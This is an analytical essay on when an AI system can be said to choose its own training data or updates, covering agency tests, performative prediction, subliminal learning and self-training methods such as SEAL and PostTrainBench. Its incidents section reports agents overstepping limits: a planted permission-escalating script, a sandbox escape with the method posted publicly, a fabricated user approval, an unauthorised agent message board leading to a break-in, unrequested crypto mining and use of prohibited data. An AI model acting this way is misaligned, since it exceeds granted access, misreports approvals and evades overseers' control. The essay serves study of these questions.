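An observer who cannot run experiments may still have a record of what a system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which kind of description predicts that record better. A device description says how the system reacts to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. If the two kinds are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

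P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that agent descriptions assign to the observed actions, averaged over many possible goals. D is the corresponding average for device descriptions. Both averages can give more weight to simpler descriptions.

Suppose the agent in case 4 takes ten steps. Each step has a probability of 0.5 under a list of its usual reactions, and 0.8 under the hypothesis that it wants a higher resolution rate. Then D is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and G is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The probability that it is an agent is about 99%.

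Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle both as a device that could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, and as an agent heading for one of the balloons. They scored each description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so a lower score is better. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.01 and the agent description 37.48. When it went straight to a balloon, the scores were 18.16 and 11.31, which means the agent description gave the path about 940 times the probability that the device description did. The agent description still scored better (72.04 against 83.53) when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even a clumsy route to a distant target is hard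 to explain as a series of reactions.

A thermostat is on "the knife edge", in their words, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The entropy rule is too, because "rank the transcripts by entropy and take the top 500" and "it wants the transcripts it is least sure of" predict the same picks, so the formula gives about 50%. The hypothesis that the rule wants to improve the assistant does worse, because it wrongly predicts that the rule will skip transcripts from a broken web form.

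The two tests can give different results for frozen models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that maps a board position directly to a move. A mechanical description would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. Orseau and colleagues say such a system strongly invites a description in terms of goals, even though it only reacts. It would generally fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would play the same moves if somebody changed the rules so that the loser won.

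Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to judging systems by past behaviour. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly may look as if it had a goal. And when a system has only a few possible actions, its behaviour is too limited for either description to predict it better than the other. The second objection is serious in case 5, where the most important act is a single yes-or-no decision to start training. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids.

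*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given goal, allowing for some incompetence, than by guessing at random. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score depends heavily on which goal the researcher tries. The entropy rule gets the maximum if the goal is to select uncertain transcripts, but could score much lower if the goal is a higher resolution rate.

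Examining a system's internals might answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, but the result is narrow because they looked only at raw weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead searches a language model's internal activity for information about its distance from a goal and the moves it plans. In case 5, evidence of that kind could help show why the agent started training.

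### Changing one's own standards

People who build programs that paint or compose have a similar problem, because a critic can always say that the program merely expresses its programmer's creativity. Kyle Jennings proposed criteria for "creative autonomy" to answer that critic. The system must be able to judge a work without asking anyone else's opinion. It must also start and guide changes to its own standards without being told when or how. Neither its judgements nor its changes may be purely random. A program that only applies standards it learned from a person would not qualify, because it does not change those standards itself.

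The entropy rule meets the first condition because it ranks transcripts without anyone's input and isn't random. But its standard is the entropy formula, which changes only when an engineer edits it. Case 1 fails the first condition because the engineer does the judging. In case 3, the model may write examples that no engineer would have thought of, but the engineers' fixed test determines which are good enough.

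In case 4, the answer depends on which standard is meant. The agent has some autonomy over what counts as good data, because it can decide that angry customers' transcripts are worth more than polite ones and later revise that judgment. But the resolution rate is still the manager's standard. Case 5 is the only one in which the agent might have adopted a new standard for itself, such as a level of accuracy that nobody asked for. These criteria suit the choice of goals better than the choice of data, because a system could choose all its training examples and still fail the criteria if it never revised its idea of a good example.

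Jennings's criteria also come with a practical check of whether an outsider could manoeuvre the system into adopting standards the outsider chose. A program with a single critic would probably fail, since the critic could keep giving feedback until the program's taste matched their own. If the program had many critics, no single critic could easily steer it. The agent in case 5 gets input from thousands of customers, which may protect it from being controlled by any one of them. The company that trained it has much more control, and if its engineers could reliably instil or remove the agent's wish to retrain, the new standard would be partly theirs.

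### Where the system ends

The thermostat gets a different verdict with its designers than without them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that something similar is true of agency in general. They argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency except relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer makes beforehand. They start from a common definition with four conditions and try to show that each depends on such a commitment:

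- An agent has a boundary. When a person uses a stick, the boundary could include the stick or leave it out. Similarly, a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, with the rest counting as its environment.
- It is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues' method can identify a source, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes.
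- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. Dismissing this as meaningless requires some further principle about which goals count.
- It adapts. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive, but it also gives the same output whenever the same input recurs, so an observer could call it fixed.

Since agency requires all four, it also depends on the frame. The dispute about frozen language models illustrates the last point. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble with the first. In its formalism, an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment. One could not tell from the equations alone whether the assistant or its customers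 were the agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their version of the problem with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their procedure labels the blueprint the decision. If an analyst leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer the decision, because people would have made a different thermometer if the temperature scale had been different.

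Case 2 has the same structure. An analyst who includes the engineers' rule, the selected transcripts and the assistant's quality will find that the rule is the decision. To an analyst who leaves out the rule, the selection itself would look like a decision, because the company would train on different transcripts if uncertain ones stopped helping. That analyst could easily credit the decision to the assistant, although the engineers did all the adapting.

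### Replies to frame-dependence

A verdict can be relative to a frame and still be objective within it. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track and stationary relative to the seat, and both are facts. Similarly, "the rule alone does not adapt" and "the rule and its engineers adapt" are both true, and much of the apparent conflict disappears once people say which system they mean. Abel and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply about boundaries, and respond that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. Their point about goals is harder to answer this way, because two observers can agree exactly on what the system is and still disagree about which goals are meaningful. Rajcic and Søgaard press this point by asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. The agent in case 5 might want to help customers or to score well on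 a measure of helpfulness, and its behaviour could be the same either way until the two goals required different actions.

Some researchers want the system itself to determine its boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that relying on an outside agent to separate a system from its surroundings leads to an infinite regress. *A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds agency in organisational closure, roughly the way a living thing's processes maintain one another, and treats statistical boundaries as descriptions derived from that closure. This approach is promising for a bacterium but less helpful for a shop's AI assistant, which runs on rented computers that other people maintain and whose parts belong together mainly because a company sells them as one product.

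Abel and colleagues admit that they have no formal proof and no rule for choosing a frame, but some frames are better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise analysts to include only variables that someone can clearly measure and change. Their procedure, which tests for a causal link between two variables by holding all the others fixed, also suggests a way to make the verdict in case 2 more stable. An analyst can add the engineers to the diagram, hold their behaviour fixed and see whether the selection still responds when its effects change. It doesn't respond in case 2, but it does in case 5, provided the agent observes the results and its objective depends on them. The verdict still depends on the frame, since somebody had to decide to include the engineers, but including them is reasonable when the question is whether the system or its designers made the choice.

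### Fixing a boundary in law

A law banning AI that improves itself has to specify what counts as the system. If the system is only the weights, a company could argue that even the agent in case 5 did not improve itself, because a separate training program changed the weights. If the system includes the whole process of creating the model, every company that trains a model is running a system that improves itself, and the ban covers most of machine learning.

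Drawing the system's boundary around all the software that runs without a person's involvement avoids both results. In case 2, the system would then include the selection rule and the training program, so it would literally improve itself. But under the test with the engineers held fixed, it would not have chosen how to improve. A legislature would have to decide whether it wanted to ban systems from improving themselves or from choosing how to improve.

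A test would also have to prevent companies from dividing a system until no part of it qualified. Kenton and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor component takes the actions that a critic component rates most highly. The critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. An analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards, when the actor and critic together are. A company could split the agent in case 5 into one program that proposes data, one that scores it and one that runs the training, and claim that none of them had decided to improve the assistant.

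The difficulty is greater for rules that limit a system's agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues for controlling the level of agency in new systems. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the same product can score high for one goal and low for another, so a regulator that set a maximum score would also have to publish the boundary and the list of goals.

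## Data and changes that no rule specified

A learning system can end up with training data that no selection rule picked, or with a lasting change that nobody requested. People tend to call all such results "emergent", a word that covers at least three different things. Influence occurs when a model's behaviour changes the world that its later training data come from. Transmission occurs when a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Initiation occurs when a model starts the process of choosing data, a goal or an update without being told to, as the agent does in case 5. Only initiation gives a strong reason to say that the system made the choice.

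### Influence on later training data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, because they help to bring about the outcomes they are about. When the bank retrains its model, it uses records of borrowers whose finances the previous model affected. Perdomo and colleagues write this kind of retraining as

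θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t rounds of retraining, ℓ is the objective, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results when people use that model. In standard theory D stays the same whatever the model does, but in this formula each model is the best fit to data that its predecessor helped produce.

Suppose the shop's assistant tells customers how many minutes a chat will take, and people who expect a long chat ask more questions. The average chat then lasts 10 minutes plus half of whatever the assistant predicted. If the objective is squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the data. The first version predicts 0, so chats average 10 minutes and retraining moves the prediction to 10. Chats now average 15 minutes, and the next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round halves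 the distance to 20. At 20, retraining no longer changes the prediction, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable.

The engineers decided to retrain on recent chats, the predictions affected the customers, and the customers' questions determined how long the chats lasted. Nothing in this process chose the data, because no part of it compared 20-minute chats with shorter ones and preferred them. The prediction would approach 20 minutes even if long chats were ruining the company.

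Retraining settles only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the objective is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough everywhere, and the data aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. If each predicted minute added 1.5 minutes to the average chat instead of half a minute, the predictions would be 0, 10, 25 and then 47.5 minutes, and would keep growing.

Even when retraining settles, it may not reach the model with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at an accurate forecast of about 72.2%, but a forecast of 75% would have a slightly lower average squared error. The coin would then land heads 72.5% of the time, so the forecast would be a little too high, but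 the coin would also be more lopsided and so easier to predict. A learner that arrived at 75% would be exploiting its influence on the coin, while plain retraining only reacts to that influence.

### Outer loops that reward influence

Some training procedures reward a model for changing its data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study changes in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. A news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to drive readers away "present" if doing so would improve the score, "revealed" if the learner would learn to do it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does it.

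In one of their experiments, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training used only the current round's reward, so the program should have learned to defect, and with a simple learning method it almost always did.

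Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which is a procedure that runs around the learning system and selects which versions to keep. Their loop trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. It also made random changes to how fast each program learned. The reward stayed the same, but in large populations the programs now often learned to cooperate. A program that had just been cooperating tended to have a higher score when the loop compared them, so the loop copied it, even though the program's own training pushed it towards defecting.

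An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward goes with each move. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time without an outer loop. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated earlier, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current move. This statistical mistake made its behaviour look farsighted.

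The same study included a simulated news service in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on what they saw. Adding the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, learners with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate learners without it. The simulated audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the result shows how an outer loop can affect users when such influence exists, but not how much influence real news services have.

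Suppose the shop trains 20 versions of its assistant every week and keeps those with the highest resolution rates. A version that irritates customers who have difficult problems until they give up and shop elsewhere could score higher, because the remaining problems are easier to solve. No engineer asked for this behavior, and no version has to aim at it, because the weekly comparison selects for it. Since engineers set up that comparison and can change it, the result is attributable to them, as Composer's bad habits were to Cursor's engineers. The assistant and its outer loop together might also count as selecting the easier customers, by the test of whether a choice depends on its effects, even if no single version does.

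### Transmission through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, closely followed their design with smaller, publicly available models. A system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally don't see, tells a "teacher" model, for example, that it loves wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a "student" model, which never sees the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of them.

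Nief and colleagues then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Wolves came up in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on the numbers. The increase depended heavily on the system prompt. Without the default system prompt that the student had seen in training, the figure for the same student fell to 12.9%. When the system prompt in both training and testing introduced the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

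In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Under suitable conditions, a gradient update that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction if both models started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a student can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the teacher's bias only if the two models share the internal structures that connect the pattern to the bias.

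Later evidence weakens the condition that both models must share a base. A shared base makes transmission much stronger, but the trait can pass without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia language models. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, whose teachers had no added bias. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up favouring the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, by a median of only 0.8 points, although the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points.

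Cloud and colleagues' analysis predicts transmission even when the teacher has no intention of hiding a message in its numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, although the order was random and no model could have put a message in it. In another family of models, OLMo, only 5% to 36% survived, and earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers within the teacher's answers largely destroyed the effect. Order therefore seems to matter more in some models than in others. A teacher could in principle skew its frequencies on purpose, but none of these experiments gives a reason to assume that it does.

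Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues later produced it in a Pythia model while training all the weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, where the strength of the effect again varied with the animal and the model.

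A variation of the experiment is more relevant to the choice of training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a teacher model is given a biasing prompt and then scores existing examples by how well they agree with its preferences. The researchers use these scores to select the examples they train the student on. According to Tang and colleagues, this can pass on a preference even between different families of models. The language model that screens support workers' notes at Airbnb might therefore pass on leanings that nobody chose through the notes it keeps, even though engineers chose the model and the threshold. An engineer who read those notes might see nothing unusual in them.

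### Changes that agents made unasked

Safety reports and press coverage from 2026 describe several incidents that partly resemble case 5, in which the agent starts training itself without being asked.

The closest case is probably in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. In a test of its abilities, Mythos 5 was asked to edit files in a folder where it lacked write permission. It planted a script that would give it write access if a program with higher privileges ran it, and would then delete itself. It also left a note in a memory file about what to do if the folder was writable in a later session. The script would have changed Mythos 5's permissions, and the note changed its stored memory, so both count as updates in the broad sense. Both were means to the assigned task, and Mythos 5 told the user about the script.

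Other incidents with Mythos 5 involved changes to work already in progress. One agent edited a job that a person had said not to edit, and cited an instruction from a supervising agent as its approval. Another made up a message from a user approving an update to an experiment, then carried out the update. Anthropic found each of these behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and saw no sign of "unexpected coherent goals".

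Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes more severe incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Some versions edited files without permission. One altered a running program to try to change where the program sent data. Another, given the task of escaping from a sealed-off computer and sending a message to a researcher, did both and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than to achieve a hidden goal. That explanation fits the edited files better than the posts, because the task required only the escape and the message.

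OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports lasting notes on a much larger scale. From May to July 2026, agents in training and testing used an internal software store as a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. This often began when one agent left a note as external memory and others found it. After engineers rebuilt the store, which wiped the board, agents created a new one. They later coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

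These agents had instructions to solve separate cybersecurity challenges. Of the challenges they discussed on the board during the break-in, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, so agents mostly used the board when they were stuck. But some agents stopped working on their own challenges and began collecting passwords and information for the group. This is the clearest sign in these accounts of agents taking up a goal that no person had assigned. They apparently got the goal from each other, and it did not concern their own training. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that had taught agents to work together on other tasks, so the designers contributed to it too.

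During one training run behind the main model in the incident, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test system became more common, and training then reinforced them. Later versions therefore learned partly from the agents' conduct, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any agent acted in order to bring this about. If a model did behave a certain way during training to affect how training changed it, that would be a model-initiated choice about an update.

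Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME, an agent developed by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. According to TechRadar's *This AI model wasn’t told to mine crypto*, the team had designed ROME for coding challenges, and nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency. The agent seems to have initiated the mining, but this was not an update because mining would not change how it behaved later.

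The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to describing such agents as "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. One of the incidents behind that article took place at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Mitchell's objection is persuasive for agents that people told to find and exploit software weaknesses, but less so for a coding agent that mines cryptocurrency.

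None of these incidents, which companies and journalists reported between March and August 2026, is a clear instance of case 5. Most look more like case 4, in which a person sets the goal and the agent picks a means that nobody mentioned. However, the public record is incomplete. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI. This difference may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or did not report.

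### Telling a choice from a side effect

If a model's behaviour changes the model's training data, an investigator can test whether the behaviour was selected for that effect. Krueger and colleagues did this by moving each program to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another program benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. A behaviour that disappears under this swapping was probably there because of its benefits. To check whether the outer loop did all the selecting, the investigator would then have to remove it, keep the model's training the same and see whether the behaviour returned. A behaviour that survives the swapping could still have been selected for its effects, because the method did not work well in the simulated news service.

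When a trait passes through a teacher model's data, researchers can compare that data with data the model did not arrange, like Tang and colleagues' random numbers. If the trait still passes, we need not suppose that the teacher selected the data to pass it on.

Initiation requires more kinds of evidence. In case 5, the company's logs would have to show that the agent issued the command to start training, and that it was not following a schedule or an instruction from another program. Somebody would also have to read the agent's instructions and decide whether any reasonable interpretation of them covered retraining. An instruction to "answer customers" probably doesn't cover it, but "keep your answers up to date" might.

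The next step is to find out what the change was for. If Mythos 5 had been able to write to the folder from the start and had still planted the script, the script would not have been a means to editing the files. In case 5, an investigator could use the earlier test with copied training tools to see whether the agent would stop once training no longer improved its answers. If it stopped, it had probably been trying to serve the customers. If it carried on, the training might serve another goal or might just be a habit, and the investigator could try to tell these apart by changing other results of the training. The agent would have initiated the change in any of these cases, but the end as well as the means would be its own only if nobody had given it the goal.

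The agent's own explanation is useful but unreliable. Anthropic examined the internal activity of early versions of Mythos Preview as they broke rules and found patterns associated with concealment, even where their written reasoning was ambiguous. Records of permission also need checking. Mythos 5 invented a user's approval for its update to an experiment, so anyone who relied on its account of the conversation would have concluded that a person had made the decision.

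## Mixed cases, where people set the procedure and the model supplies the content

In case 3, engineers prompt the model to write practice examples and use a fixed test to select which ones go into training. It is hard to credit the result wholly to either party, because the engineers did not write the examples and may never read them, but the model did not decide that there would be any training. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems of roughly this kind and given them names such as "self-adapting", which suggest that the model carries out the whole process. It is fairer to ask who made each of the five decisions in a learning loop: which data are available, which of them to use, what counts as success, how the system changes, and whether to use the changed version.

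### A model that writes its own training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a language model on text the model has written. In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short factual passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The paper calls this list a self-edit. An inner step then fine-tunes the model, giving it a small amount of further training on the passage and the self-edit. The updated model must answer questions about the passage without seeing it again.

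An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. For each self-edit, the researchers' program fine-tunes three fresh copies of the model, each with a different random seed, for a total of 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 small training runs. The program keeps the self-edit with the highest average score for each passage. It then discards the fine-tuned copies and trains the original model on the 50 selected self-edits, which makes similar self-edits more likely in the next round.

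The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own statements to the training data raised accuracy to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Training on statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's statements was larger when the researchers trained the model on 200 passages at once, with 43.8% against 39.4%.

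The prompts in the paper's appendix show that people decided what kind of text the self-edits would contain, and the model then wrote it. The main prompt asks for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". Others ask for a long list, a very long list, several rewritings of the passage, or a question-and-answer version, which the researchers label "self-qa". People also wrote the code that splits the output into separate training documents, at each line break or at each new question.

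| Form that the prompt asks for | Accuracy before the outer loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewritten passages | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

The form people requested for the self-edits mattered at least as much as what the model learned about writing them. Asking for rewritten passages instead of implications added 9.7 points without the outer loop, whereas two rounds of the loop with the original prompt added 7.3. Crediting the training data to the model because it wrote every word therefore leaves out a human decision that had a larger measured effect than the loop.

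The division of labour is different in SEAL's other experiment, on puzzles in which a small model must work out how a grid of coloured squares changes. Instead of writing examples, the model fills in a form with four yes-or-no choices about how to vary the examples it has, such as by resizing the grids, and one choice about which parts of the text to learn from, for a total of 32 combinations. It also sets the learning rate (the multiple η in a gradient update) and the number of passes through the data, which the researchers set in the passage experiment.

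After the outer loop, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. A human-designed configuration scored 100%, but the researchers had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. In the puzzle experiment, the model has more control over how it changes but much less over what it learns from.

### A model that sets its own practice tasks

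In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them. To make a task, the model writes a short computer program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the other two: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself.

People chose these three types of task, and they wrote the checks that each proposal has to pass. The program must run without errors, avoid certain software packages and give the same output twice. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it. They also wrote the reward for proposing a task:

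reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

Here s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the task. If the model makes eight attempts, the proposal earns 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and nothing for eight or none. The formula therefore favours the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve.

Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all its practice tasks were about code. Overall, it scored slightly higher than similar models trained on thousands of tasks collected by people.

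The part of the model that proposes tasks resembles the redesign of case 2 in which a second network learns which transcripts to pick. It proposes certain tasks because it has learned to, so it seems to meet Dretske's condition for a system's own behaviour. The result is mixed under Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a choice would change if its effects did. If the model became good at sorting lists, easy sorting tasks would stop earning a reward and it would learn to propose something else. But the reward depends on how often the model succeeds, not on whether practice improves it. If hard tasks stopped being useful, perhaps because they had filled up with pointless arithmetic, the model would keep proposing them until the researchers rewrote the reward formula.

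In SEAL, by contrast, the reward comes from testing the model after the update. If some self-edits stopped helping, others would be rewarded instead, and the model would learn to write differently without any action by the researchers, at least while the outer loop was running. By this test, the choice of training data is more attributable to the model in SEAL than in Absolute Zero, although Absolute Zero's developers describe their system as proposing tasks that "maximize its own learning progress".

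### A model that edits its own weights

In SEAL and Absolute Zero, an ordinary training program changes the model's weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed that program. They gave a model with 27 billion weights the means to read and overwrite them, and blocked it from using gradients or any other training method. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems.

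The opening message told the model that the weights were its own and asked it to edit them to get better at competition mathematics. It also reported that, on 256 practice problems, nearly all the answers the model finished were right, but it often ran out of space before finishing. The model was to find an edit that clearly reduced how often this happened without significantly lowering accuracy, or submit nothing. The message also recommended reading the failed answers, finding the components behind the failure, trying changes of several strengths and keeping only what helped on fresh problems.

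The model's main tool was a Python session in which it could inspect and replace weights. It could also, up to 20 times per session, either run itself on practice problems with and without an edit or record its own internal activity. Its edits applied to a copy, so the weights it was reasoning with stayed the same. The software blocked changes to a few parts of the network, such as the output layer.

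The researchers also supplied a helper function that weakens a matrix's output along a chosen direction. In an early session, the model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction that separated them, and used the helper to remove 5% of that direction from one layer. The edit gained 1.1 points. The researchers had supplied the kind of edit, and the model supplied the direction, the layer and the strength.

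The model mostly decided which edit to keep. In the sessions that produced the larger gains, the researchers' software tested each finished edit once, on 256 problems the model could not read, and reported the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit, and no fixed threshold determined the choice. Over eight sessions it withdrew five times. In three of these, none of its edits had passed its own tests, and in the other two the software's check had shown a gain of only 0.2 points.

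The three edits the model submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the original accuracy of 57.2%. Every session started again from the original weights, so these gains did not build on one another, and 6.6 points is the best result of eight attempts. The edit that achieved it raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The model had little evidence that this edit was its best, because the software's check showed a gain of 2.5 points both for this edit and for the one that gained only 0.5 points on the unseen problems.

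### Agents that run training experiments

In the weight-editing sessions, people still specified the kind of change. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose that too. They gave the agents a small language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, a test on which to improve its score, internet access and ten hours on one powerful chip. They granted the agents "complete freedom in your approach" and told them never to ask for feedback. The main restrictions were that the agents could not train on the test's own questions, alter the scoring program or substitute a different model.

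One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve a model's score on a test of Python programming. It searched the web for training data and wrote a filter that used more than 70 function names to exclude anything resembling the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit. It then cut the number to 20,000 and later used 30,000, and the model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The filter was a selection rule like the one in case 2, except that an agent had written it. The agent therefore made the selection, according to the argument that whoever writes a rule makes its choices.

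In March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2% across all the tests, compared with 7.5% before that training and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Agents sometimes beat those developers on narrow skills. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

The agents chose fairly similar methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and only agents running Claude models added any reinforcement learning. *TrainExplorer* (2026) attributes this preference for familiar methods to the knowledge already in the agents' language models. Its developers built a procedure that makes agents propose and compare a wider range of strategies. The agents' choice of method therefore partly reflects how they were created, and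 people can widen or narrow the range of methods an agent considers without telling it which one to use.

Some agents also used data that the rules prohibited. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could read. Even if they are right, it would be odd to attribute this choice of data to the people who had prohibited it.

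Agents can run far more experiments than a person could follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by about a tenth. Karpathy chose the goal but could hardly have chosen all 700 experiments himself.

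These agents are close to case 4, in which a manager asks for a higher resolution rate and the agent picks the means. Unlike in case 4, the instructions explicitly asked for training, and the agents trained a different model, not themselves.

### Who made each decision

| System | Which data are available | Which data to use | What counts as success | How the system changes | Whether to use the result |
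|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, passages | People pick the passages | The model writes the text, in a form that people set | People supply the questions and answers | People set the method and its settings | People's program keeps the best of five self-edits |
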